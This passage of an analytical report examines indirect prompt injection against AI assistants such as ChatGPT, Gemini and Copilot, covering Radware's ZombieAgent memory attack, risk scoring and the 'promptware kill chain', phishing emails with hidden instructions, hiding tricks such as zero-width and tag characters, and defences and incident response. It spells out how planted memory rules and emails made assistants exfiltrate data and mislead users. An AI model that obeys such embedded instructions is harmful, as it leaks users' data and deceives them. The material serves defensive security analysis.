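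The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail. ChatGPT then read the inbox, found the attacker's email and followed the instructions in it. OpenAI's servers made the requests, so the attack needed no suspicious activity in the victim's browser. Radware also put instructions in a file, and the attack worked once the victim shared that file with ChatGPT.

#### Instructions in memory

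Radware next made the attack persist across conversations. OpenAI had anticipated this too. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat once it had used Connectors there, and it would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

But ChatGPT could read its memory first and use Connectors afterwards. A malicious file caused ChatGPT to save two rules to its memory. One was that whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT should read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses stayed in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory did not apply. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each of the user's questions.

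In 2024, Rehberger's SpAIware stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI responded by closing the route it used to send data out. ZombieAgent also used memory, but sent data out by a new route. Because the memory made ChatGPT return to an email, an attacker could presumably also change the task by sending a new email with the same subject. Radware also altered medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice.

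Another version of ZombieAgent collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same payload to each address. Radware (2026) calls this a potential "worm-like" campaign. The comparison is reasonable, but in Morris II the assistant copied the malicious text into its own replies, while here the attacker's server copied and sent it. A company could interrupt ZombieAgent's spread by blocking that server or its emails.

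Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version that it said worked 100 percent of the time. Radware does not give the number of trials, but the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, which is more outside confirmation than most of these demonstrations have. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. The news aggregator Particle.news says in *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* that OpenAI restricted which links from emails ChatGPT may open. That would block the addresses listed in the attacker's email, although an aggregator's summary is weak evidence of what OpenAI changed. Radware describes no real victims.

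### Flaws in one product and causes in several

Some of these flaws were ordinary bugs in particular products, and the vendors could fix them completely. Gemini's voice function skipped the text of links. Copilot Search displayed HTML before making it safe, and Copilot Personal checked only the first of two identical requests. Engineers can fix each of these bugs and test the fix without improving the language model's ability to recognise attacks.

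Several attacks exploited trust in a familiar address. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact and that would contact any other server on request. Microsoft had said in July 2025 that it looked for variants of reported flaws, yet SearchLeak worked on a Microsoft 365 Copilot product. Yair's redirect relied on the same kind of trust, because Gemini approved the first site and then followed its redirect to another. Taler advises reviewing every permitted site for functions that fetch outside content, which is tedious but finite, unlike listing every possible wording of an injection.

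Several safeguards also covered only one moment or one order of events. Google's original defence against delayed instructions ended with the current turn, and OpenAI's separation of memory from Connectors worked in only one direction. Adding another special case closes the known gap, but labels like those in FIDES are a more general fix because a context that has received untrusted text stays untrusted through all later steps.

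The hardest problem to fix was that the software could not determine whether the user wanted an action. Gemini created the event in Miggo's attack because of instructions in an invitation, and it opened a window after the user answered "yes" to something else. Copilot treated a click on a link as a typed request. Varonis notes that other researchers had already found the same weakness in links to ChatGPT and Perplexity. These services could fill in the question and wait for the user to submit it, which would keep most of the convenience, but some people would submit a long question they hadn't written without reading it.

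## 2025–2026: how the risk has been scored and classified

Nassi and colleagues wanted to change the industry's view that attacks on AI products carry little risk, so they gave each of their attacks on Gemini a risk score. Nassi then wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain* with Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Bruce Schneier. It sorts attacks by their stages, as analysts do with conventional malware. Both methods put very different attacks on a common scale, which helps a company decide what to fix first. But the results depend on judgements that readers can easily miss if they see only the headline figure.

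### Scoring the Gemini attacks

The scoring method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, then use a risk matrix to combine the two ratings into one risk level. Nassi and colleagues adapted the method for a private individual who uses Gemini.

Each attack was rated from negligible to critical for its impact on the victim's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, and the worst of the four ratings became its overall impact. For privacy, revealing which town the victim is in counts as moderate, stealing calendar events as severe and stealing emails as critical. A financial loss becomes critical above $10,000, a threshold that suits a household better than a company.

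For likelihood, they gave each attack 0 to 3 points on six factors and took the average. More points mean an easier attack. These are the scores for email theft, first against Gemini as it was in early 2025 and then with the defences the study proposes:

| Factor | Scores 3 | Scores 0 | Early 2025 | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Restricted tools, such as commercial spyware | 3 | 1 |
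| Expertise | Layperson | Group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | None, or public information | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User's part | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |

The averages are

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15/6 = 2.5

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

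An average of at least 2.4 is "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 is "unlikely". Email theft has a critical impact, so its risk in the matrix is critical without the defences and medium with them.

"Likelihood" here means how easy the attack would be for someone who decided to try it. The score doesn't account for how many people would want to try or how often they would succeed, and the researchers measured neither. The second set of scores is a forecast, based on Nassi and colleagues' reasoning that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a GPU cluster, details of how the defences work and several months of preparation. They don't report trying to get past the defences themselves.

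### What one point changes

The forecast is only just inside the "unlikely" band. If the attacker needed only one GPU server instead of a cluster, the equipment score would rise from 1 to 2 and the average to 8/6, or 1.33. That average falls in the "moderately likely" band and would make email theft a high risk.

The same extra point would affect the whole study, because every class of attack received the same scores for the improved Gemini. Six attacks, including the Zoom call and the theft of meeting titles, would move from medium to high risk, and four more would move from low to medium. The claim that the defences would bring every risk down to medium or below therefore holds at a total of 7 points but not at 8.

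Giving every class the same scores is also hard to justify, because the study's five proposed defences don't all apply to every class. All five apply when an injected instruction opens another app, but only one applies when the calendar agent misuses its own tools, for example to delete a meeting. That defence asks the user to confirm when Gemini uses a second tool of the same agent in one run. An attacker would presumably need less time and equipment to get past one defence than five.

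The early 2025 score is also somewhat uncertain. The study gives 2 points for knowledge if the attacker needs the victim's email address and 1 if they need the victim's password. The email payload also named one of the victim's correspondents, knowledge that falls somewhere between the two. Taking off a point would make the attack "likely" and reduce the risk from critical to very high.

The car standard uses different weights. Its example scale, reproduced in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), gives more points to harder attacks, with up to 19 for preparation time but only 8 for expertise. Engineers add the points, and a total of 25 or more gives the lowest feasibility rating, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. The standard's five factors, listed in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), do not include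 the user's part, which Nassi and colleagues added.

On the car scale, an attack that needed an expert (6 points), specialised equipment (4) and up to six months (17) would reach 27 points before engineers considered what the attacker had to know. If the same expert needed only a week, the total would fall to 11, in the band for the most feasible attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that preparation time and expertise depend on what experts know when they rate the attack. A newly published technique can therefore make an old rating badly wrong.

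### The 73 percent figure

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. In the text, however, they list four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71 percent. They do not explain the difference, but the 73 percent probably comes from the summary table, which lists the Zoom attack twice, once for the invitation and once for the email. Counting both entries would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

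The table also does not follow the study's rule that the overall impact is the worst of the four impact ratings. For the file download, it lists the safety impact as moderate but the overall impact as minor. Applying the rule would make the download a high risk and raise the share to 11 of 14, or 79 percent. The impact of false information in Gemini's memory is minor in the text and negligible in the table, but this does not affect the share.

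These discrepancies matter less than the impact ratings. In the study's matrix, an attack is high risk if it is at least "likely" and has at least a moderate impact. Even if every attack lost four likelihood points, 10 of the 14 would still be high risk.

Four of those ten attacks are rated only moderate in impact: the abusive message, the boiler, the lights and the location test. The study's definition of "moderate" uses these same outcomes as examples, so their ratings follow directly from how the researchers wrote the scale. If they had called all four minor, the share would have been 6 of 14, or 43 percent. An employer might well care more about a deleted meeting than about an employee's lights, but the study rates the deleted meeting as minor because the victim can reschedule it.

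The percentage looks more precise than it is, but the study's broader point is still well supported. Stealing emails or filming someone through their phone is serious on any reasonable scale, and the researchers did both without special equipment.

### Whether a later attack needed an expert

Miggo's calendar attack, published in January 2026, casts doubt on the forecast that attackers would need GPU clusters and months of preparation. It got past Google's detection model using natural language instructions, according to *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026), and SecurityWeek describes the payload as simple. If a skilled attacker could write such a payload in a day on a laptop, knowing only the victim's email address, the likelihood total would return to 15, its value before Google added its defences.

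That calculation may be too pessimistic. Miggo's researchers are security professionals, and text that is easy to read can still take a long time to find. A colleague was also better placed than a stranger to read the stolen summary, and none of the six factors reflects this.

Miggo's attack also did not test the defences in the study. Gemini read the victim's events, then created a new one in the same turn. The proposed confirmation for a second tool might have stopped this, but Google's actual rules let Gemini create events without asking. Miggo's result is evidence against the assumption that only a machine-learning specialist can get past a modern classifier, but it provides little evidence of how well the proposed confirmation would work.

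Nassi and colleagues did not include a countdown before each action as a defence in their forecast, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. They did include confirmations, although these also rely on the user. Yair later found a way around Gemini's confirmations.

### The seven stages of the kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the steps an attacker takes, which defenders use to look for places to interrupt an attack. The first version of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, in January 2026, had five stages. A February revision added reconnaissance and command and control. In an essay published that month, Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" suggests a single, simple flaw and draws attention away from what happens afterwards. They use the Gemini invitation that started a Zoom call as an example:

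| Stage | What happens | The Gemini invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious instructions enter the context | Gemini reads the event's title |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | The title gives Gemini a false role and tells it to wait for "thanks" |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which data and tools it can reach | Not demonstrated |
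| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one session | The event stays on the calendar |
| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker | Not demonstrated |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other apps, devices or people | Gemini opens Zoom |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The phone transmits video of the victim |

An attack can skip stages. The calendar attackers did not need reconnaissance because they already knew which tools Gemini had. Reconnaissance in a promptware attack comes after the break-in, rather than before it as is usual in conventional hacking, because the compromised model carries it out. The paper's only example of reconnaissance is the 2024 study that introduced the word "promptware".

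Command and control requires persistence, since the assistant has to keep following the original instructions in order to fetch new ones. Only two of the cases achieved command and control through the language model alone. In October 2024, Rehberger planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it check a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for new instructions. In the other case, Reprompt, the attacker's server sent Copilot one question after another.

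### Counting stages in 36 cases

The paper analyses 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, none of which has more than five stages. The middle column below shows the paper's counts of cases with at least four stages. The last column shows a recount, based on the paper's individual entries, that does not treat a stored email, file or event as persistence.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Without stored items as persistence |
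|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 17 |

According to the abstract, which is reproduced on Schneier's website, at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages. The table's total is 22, and the individual entries support it. The difference may come from an error in the text, because one passage lists two five-stage attacks in 2024 and the table lists three.

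The recount matters because almost any attack on a workplace assistant counts as persistent if the malicious instructions only need to remain in stored mail. Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from the stronger kind, in which instructions enter the assistant's memory. That distinction is useful, but each kind adds one stage to the total. If an employee only asks about the current week, the assistant will stop retrieving a malicious calendar event once that week is over, whereas an instruction in memory remains until someone removes it.

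Even in the stricter count, attacks with four or more stages rose from 5 of 12 cases to 12 of 21. This increase cannot be generalized to all attacks because the researchers chose prominent work, and a new attack with several stages is more likely to become prominent than another simple one. The three cases from 2023 are also too few to establish a trend. The products changed as well. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involve coding assistants, which can often run programs and so let an attacker do more.

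An attack with more stages also does not necessarily do more harm. Morris II has five stages, but its creators ran it only on an email program they had written. The November 2024 theft from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, had three stages, and the attacker persuaded the agent to hand over about $47,000. A two-stage attack in which an email makes Copilot reveal a planned merger could do more damage than a worm that copies a harmless message to every mailbox in a company.

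### Whether promptware is malware

Brodt and colleagues compare promptware with Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. They make the comparison because all of these attacks proceed in several stages. It does not concern scale, and it could easily mislead readers about the calendar attacks, which the researchers carried out on their own accounts.

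In January, the security company Kodem published a detailed critique of the five-stage version, *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026). Kodem agrees that injection is only the entry point but calls the malware label "evocative—but imprecise". It points out that promptware has no executable file, persists only some of the time, spreads through people's working routines and can do only what the assistant's permissions allow. Kodem prefers to call these attacks exploits of agentic applications.

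Some of these objections are stronger than others. Malware does not have to be a separate program, since the macro viruses of the 1990s spread inside Word documents. Promptware can also replicate, as Morris II did, although that worm relied on people sending the emails. The objection about persistence is stronger, because a conventional virus runs the same instructions each time, while a model may ignore an injected instruction once and follow it the next time. Defenders who take the comparison with malware too literally might also look for an infected file, when the harmful item is a sentence in an invitation and the program that acts on it is working normally.

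Kodem's most useful criticism concerns privilege escalation, which the paper equates with jailbreaking. Kodem argues that the tools an assistant may use, and the checks on them, limit the damage in a real system, and that many serious attacks require no jailbreak. EchoLeak, for example, relied on access that Copilot already had. The paper still records privilege escalation for EchoLeak, on the grounds that Copilot automatically mixed the email with internal material.

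In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026), who works for the AI security company Preamble, distinguishes "alignment bypass", which is overcoming a model's refusals, from "capability abuse", which is misusing permissions the assistant already has. EchoLeak is mainly capability abuse. Training a model to resist jailbreaks helps with alignment bypass, while capability abuse calls for fewer permissions or better checks on tools. The distinction also fits the NCSC's description of a language model as a confusable deputy, which doesn't rely on a comparison with malware.

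McHugh's own model describes the parts of an attack instead of its stages. One part is the "return channel", the route by which results reach the attacker, such as EchoLeak's image address. The kill chain includes such routes only as part of its final stage, even though vendors have often stopped these attacks by closing them. McHugh's model also covers attacks without a return channel, such as one that deletes a meeting.

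Kodem also asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and there is some reason for doubt. The paper lists Reprompt among attacks on enterprise tools, although the target was the consumer version of Copilot. It also says the 2023 study by Greshake and colleagues attacked ChatGPT plugins, which the study did not test. Kodem adds that the paper relies partly on media reports and blog posts without grading the evidence. This criticism is fair, but for many attacks on commercial assistants, the discoverer's blog post is the most direct account available.

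The February revision only partly addresses one of Kodem's criticisms. Kodem had objected that the chain left out reconnaissance, meaning how an attacker chooses a target and prepares a payload for it. The new reconnaissance stage covers only the information the model gathers after the injection. Much of the work on Aim's Copilot attack came before the injection, in the three months Aim's researchers spent studying the product.

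Other researchers classify attacks quite differently. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count more than a dozen earlier taxonomies of prompt injection and jailbreaking, organised by features such as the attacker's goal, the delivery route or the stage of the attack. They find that the lists from standards bodies and industry groups share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Their own system sorts attacks by how the text gets the model to comply. The calendar titles would belong to at least two of its classes, because they imitated Google's markers and gave Gemini a false role. The system deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, so an instruction to delete a meeting and one to start a Zoom call could receive the same labels.

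The kill chain is more useful to an employer deciding which features to switch on, who needs to know what an injected instruction could reach. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application open to injection is less dangerous if it has no lasting memory, no connection to other apps and no powerful tools. Their review of defences found many ways to block injections and jailbreaks, but only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control and none against reconnaissance. The defences it classes as prevention, such as keeping instructions and data in separate models, all made the assistant significantly less convenient to use.

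## August–December 2026: attempts in real mail and the state of protection

By the autumn of 2026, criminals were sending phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. Researchers had already shown that such instructions could work on Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, but it was unclear how often criminals' attempts did any damage. There is good evidence that instructions were planted, but the public reports from these months contain almost none that assistants obeyed them or that victims lost data or money. The reports are easy to misread because they tend not to separate these three claims.

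### Phishing emails written for two readers

On 7 October, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign aimed at employees and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample email that looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in the "From" and "To" fields. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation.

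The email had a password-protected attachment and gave the employee the password. Security software often can't inspect a locked file, and opening this one would have led to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained hidden instructions that could make the employee's assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. An employee who had ignored the email might then go back to it.

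Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false "priority action" to the assistant's summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. This is technically one of the simplest attacks. It needs only the tool that reads mail, and the assistant never asks for approval because the employee makes the change, probably in a different program.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino gives no dates for it, names no targeted assistant and reports no case in which an assistant obeyed. Criminals already had the idea before October, since Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier.

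Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how each tool extracts and prepares an email. Barracuda often saw attackers use HTML comments, text made invisible through styling, encoded text and zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. A tool that passes on only the visible words would drop the comments and the invisible text, but zero-width characters might survive. Encoded text would get through if it was in the body of the message, though the model would have to decode it.

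An email can also contain two versions of the same message, one in HTML and one in plain text, and a mail program normally displays only one. TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* quotes Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint as saying that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. He says the unseen version "might" contain an injection, which does not confirm that Proofpoint found one.

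### Millions of suspicious emails without an injection

Hidden characters do not prove an attack on an assistant. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes phishing emails that contained Unicode "tag" characters, the invisible characters Rehberger used against Copilot in 2024. Microsoft found the emails while looking for prompt injections.

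Microsoft (2026) reported that its search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily number reached 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high until mid-May. About 96 percent of the flagged messages came from a campaign offering business loans and credit. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to an assistant. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words.

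Counting these messages as attempted injections would have given a total of more than a million a day. The invisible characters do not seem to have helped the senders much, because other layers of Microsoft's protection flagged over 99 percent of the messages without relying on those characters.

Attackers seem to have made little use of tag characters to hide instructions in the mail Microsoft could see before February. The first version of Microsoft's search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Once Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining messages came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing text hidden with tag characters. The search did not cover the other hiding methods that Barracuda listed, or instructions in plain sight like those in EchoLeak.

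### Tools for sale

Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that criminals were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes some services that started at about $150 a month and offered to create malicious emails and PDF files, and others for calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF that instructed an AI agent to find spreadsheets and send them out.

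An advertisement shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but not that the tool gets past Google's or Microsoft's defences, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Underhill adds that several of the techniques were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not established that they were widely exploited. Nassi and colleagues forecast that an attacker facing better defences would need advanced AI skills and months of preparation. If the tools work, they weaken that forecast, because a buyer could rent the product of someone else's skills and preparation.

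### PromptSpy was a simulation

In August, some coverage presented PromptSpy, a research simulation by the security company Forcepoint, as a new attack by hackers. One example is the headline of Antipov (2026), *Вы видите приглашение, ИИ — приказ* ("You see an invitation, the AI sees an order"), although the article itself describes the project correctly.

PromptSpy simulates a chain of AI agents that invent a sender, build a profile of the recipient, choose a pretext and write an email, such as an invitation to a security conference. The recipient sees an ordinary invitation, while a simulated email assistant also processes hidden text. Antipov describes hidden instructions for the assistant to trust the sender, leave out a phishing warning and encourage the user to follow a link.

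In *PromptSpy*, Kumar states that the aim was "not to demonstrate executable prompt injection" and labels the example a concept. The simulator illustrates how an assistant's output might change, but it does not carry out arbitrary instructions. PromptSpy is therefore weaker evidence than the calendar study or EchoLeak, in which commercial assistants carried out injected instructions. It was not a campaign and had no victims.

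Forcepoint later ran a real laboratory test, reported in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney used a single email summariser with no added protection and set the criteria for success in advance. The result is a warning to companies that connect a model to a mailbox themselves, but it is weak evidence about Copilot or Gemini, which have several layers of defence.

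Forcepoint has better evidence of real attempts from the web. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports payloads on live web pages, including some meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal API keys. Google has also found such text, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but some of it was harmless, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone. A workplace assistant that searches the web could read any of these pages. Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*) that the impact grows with the AI's privileges and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. The invoice email suggests that summarising is riskier in an office, where a false summary can lead someone to make a payment.

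| Source | What it found | Date | Assistant | Did an assistant obey? | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, reported by Mascellino | Phishing emails with hidden instructions | Published October 2026 | Not named | No case reported | None reported |
| Proofpoint, reported by Underhill | Advertised tools and a test PDF | July 2026 | Not named | No case reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | Invisible characters in loan offers | February to May 2026 | None; the target was email filters | Not applicable | None from injection |
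| Kumar | PromptSpy | By August 2026 | Simulated | Only in the simulation | None |
| Gibney | Laboratory test of hidden text | After PromptSpy | One unprotected summariser | Yes | None |

### Why a loss could go unnoticed

The lack of confirmed losses is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a promptware attack can be mistaken for ordinary invoice fraud. If an employee changed a supplier's bank details because of a false line in an assistant's summary, the company would find an invoice email and a payment to a criminal. To identify promptware, an investigator would have to inspect the email's hidden text and find a record of the summary, and few people would think to look for either.

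Criminals can also misuse an assistant without injecting anything. At the Black Hat conference in August, Barracuda demonstrated what an intruder could do with Copilot after taking over an employee's account. The intruder used it to identify valuable targets and then, according to Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), to draft a convincing email to the chief executive in the employee's style. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Copilot also created an inbox rule that sent sign-in alerts to the Deleted Items folder. Hiding outside text from the assistant would not have helped, because the attacker typed the requests directly, so the company needed to keep the intruder out of the account.

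### How far the models resist

Newer models are much better at ignoring known injections. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases even without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all. Newer versions of both models were available by late 2026, so these figures are only a baseline.

Even a perfect score leaves some room for failure. Suppose each attack has the same probability p of working, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in 949 attempts is

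(1 − p)⁹⁴⁹

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0032. A result of zero is therefore compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases reuse the same tasks and injections and so are not independent.

The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test, which nobody had adapted to the model. Nasr and colleagues found with GPT-5 Mini that a model can resist a fixed attack every time and still do badly against an adaptive one. Most attacks in such benchmarks also try to make the assistant take an action, whereas Barracuda's invoice email only needed to get a false sentence into a summary. A very good score could therefore be little evidence that a model resists that kind of deception.

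An employer comparing products should therefore ask what each vendor's test counted as a success, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt. It should also ask which tools were available and whether the product's filters and confirmations were switched on. If two vendors' tests differ on these points, their percentages can't be used to rank the products.

Microsoft says it has deployed protections in Copilot and that, in multiple cases, behaviours reported earlier could no longer be reproduced. This is useful evidence about old attacks, but several new attacks on Copilot have worked after Microsoft fixed earlier ones.

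### What administrators can change

Underhill recommends enforcing access limits and approvals independently of the AI model, in line with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Administrators cannot retrain Gemini or Copilot, but they can control much of what these assistants read and what happens after they read it.

| Measure | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Add only known senders' invitations to calendars automatically | A new client's meeting may be missing | Known senders, the invitation email and events already on the calendar |
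| Share only free and busy times with colleagues by default | Colleagues can't see what a meeting is about | Theft by any route other than a shared event |
| Switch off data sources the assistant doesn't need | It can no longer search them | The remaining sources, and any file the user points it to |
| Keep outside email out of Copilot's answers | Copilot can't compare a client's email with the contract | Messages from a colleague's account, and other outside content |
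| Remove hidden text before the assistant reads a message | Some legitimate formatting or symbols may disappear | Instructions in plain sight |
| Require approval before data leaves the company | Delays and approval fatigue | Approvals given by mistake, and false statements in replies |
| Confirm new payment details with the supplier by phone | A few minutes for each change | Deceptions that don't involve a payment |
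| Log what the assistant reads and which tools it calls | Storage, staff time and another store of private data | Everything, until someone reads the log |

The phone call is the best first step because it protects against the invoice attack that Barracuda described and works equally well against a forged email with no AI involved. The employee should call a number the company already has, since an attacker can put a false one in the email or the summary. Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details.

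#### Invitations and sharing

Google Workspace administrators should set calendars to add invitations only from known senders by default, and limit employees' ability to choose "From everyone". This matters most for staff whose addresses are public. Recruiters and salespeople receive many genuine invitations from strangers, so a company might leave "From everyone" on for them and restrict what their assistants can reach instead. Outlook raises the same problem because it adds invitations as tentative meetings, though Microsoft's email filter can quarantine some malicious messages first.

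Sharing only free and busy times would have removed most of the value of Miggo's attack, in which Gemini copied private meetings into a new event. The setting causes little inconvenience in a large company where most colleagues don't need to know what each other's meetings are about. It would be more disruptive for a small team that plans its work through a shared calendar.

#### Data and tools

An assistant used to arrange meetings does not need access to all of Drive. If a company gives it that access, a successful injection can reach contracts and salary files as well as the calendar. Sensitivity labels are a less drastic option for Copilot. They can exclude particular confidential files, but only if someone labels the files correctly.

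Administrators should be most cautious about features that run without a request from the user, such as automated flows in Workspace Studio. Most of the attacks on Gemini and Copilot worked only once the victim asked a suitable question. A flow that processes every incoming email doesn't need that question, and it may run when nobody is watching. Tools that only read are safer to automate than those that send messages, share files or delete events.

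#### Outside destinations

Underhill advises restricting an agent's connections to approved applications and destinations. This can be a strong control for an assistant that a company runs itself. It is harder to apply to a commercial assistant, because a company's network filter covers only traffic from the company's computers. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ZombieAgent, the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's or OpenAI's servers, so a filter at the office would not have detected it.

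The administrator therefore depends partly on the vendor to block such routes. Workspace Studio's rules for flows offer more direct control, but a strict rule stops employees from automating messages to clients. An approved destination can also leak data if an outsider has access to it, for example through a shared document.

#### Hidden text and logs

Microsoft recommends removing or standardising invisible characters before an AI assistant reads an email. A company can do this most easily in an assistant it has built itself. The filter has to allow for legitimate uses of these characters, such as in flag emojis. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted by Arntz, supports removing hidden content but calls it "an arms race", since each new encoding trick opens another hole.

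The most useful logs record the items an assistant retrieved, the tools it called and the data it sent to them. An answer's citations are not enough, because both Slack AI and Copilot left the attacker's message out of theirs. The logs will contain private text, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them too soon, the evidence could be gone before anyone notices a problem.

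### Responding to a suspicious invitation

An employee asks Gemini about Thursday's meetings, thanks it for the answer and later notices an unfamiliar calendar event whose description contains instructions to an AI assistant. Nobody yet knows whether Gemini followed them. The order of the next steps matters because some obvious reactions would destroy evidence or trigger the instructions again.

1. **Stop using that conversation.** The injected text may still be in the context, waiting for another "yes" or "thanks". The employee should leave the conversation without deleting it, and should not ask Gemini to explain the event, because Gemini would have to read it again.

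2. **Save the event and the invitation email.** The administrator needs the full title and description, the organiser's address, the guest list and the times at which the event arrived or changed. A screenshot will miss hidden text, so the saved email should include its original source, with both the HTML and plain-text versions. This has to happen before anyone blocks the sender in Google Calendar, because blocking removes the event.

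3. **Save the logs and the conversation.** These should cover the period from the invitation's arrival to the present, including what Gemini retrieved and any tools it called. If the logs don't record tool calls, the changes in the employee's account become the main evidence.

4. **Disconnect the assistant.** The administrator should cut off its access to the employee's mail, calendar and files, and pause any automated flows. The employee loses the assistant for a while, but can still use the calendar itself. Disconnecting it does not reverse anything it has already done.

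5. **Remove stored instructions.** Once copies are safe, the administrator can delete the event and the invitation email, which the assistant might otherwise retrieve again. The employee should also check Gemini's saved information and scheduled tasks, since Yair's attack changed both. In ZombieAgent, an entry in memory sent ChatGPT back to an email, so deleting only one of the two would have left part of the attack in place. The search should go back further than the invitation. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief whose assistant strongly recommends a supplier, weeks after the finance chief clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog.

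6. **Check the calendar for changes.** The administrator should look for new events, altered descriptions, added guests and deleted meetings. An event with a dull title such as "free" may contain a summary of private meetings. If so, the sharing settings and guest list show who could have read it.

7. **Check messages, files and rules.** This includes sent mail, drafts, chat messages and any files whose sharing settings have changed. Inbox rules are worth checking too, because a rule that hides sign-in alerts would suggest that someone has broken into the account. The company would then also have to change the password and end all active sessions. An injection alone doesn't give the attacker the password, but the same precautions make sense if login codes may have leaked or the employee typed a password into a linked page.

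8. **Find out which links were opened.** The browser history on the employee's computer and phone may show a page that Gemini opened. A long web address can itself contain the stolen text, which helps to establish what was lost. Nobody should open the address to test it. An image request may not appear in the browser history, and a request from the vendor's servers certainly won't, so the administrator may need to ask Google for its records.

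9. **Search for other recipients.** The same invitation may be on other calendars, possibly from a different sender. A search for distinctive phrases as well as the address will catch more copies, although an attacker can easily vary the wording.

The administrator can then say how far the attack got. If Gemini retrieved the event but gave a normal answer and called no unexpected tools, the company has found a planted instruction but no sign that the assistant followed it. If Gemini created an event called "free" containing the day's private meetings, it followed the instruction. A loss is confirmed only if there is evidence that someone without permission read that event. If the logs are missing, the company doesn't know how far the attack got.

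Under EU data protection law, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, so it may have to report before Google has answered its questions.
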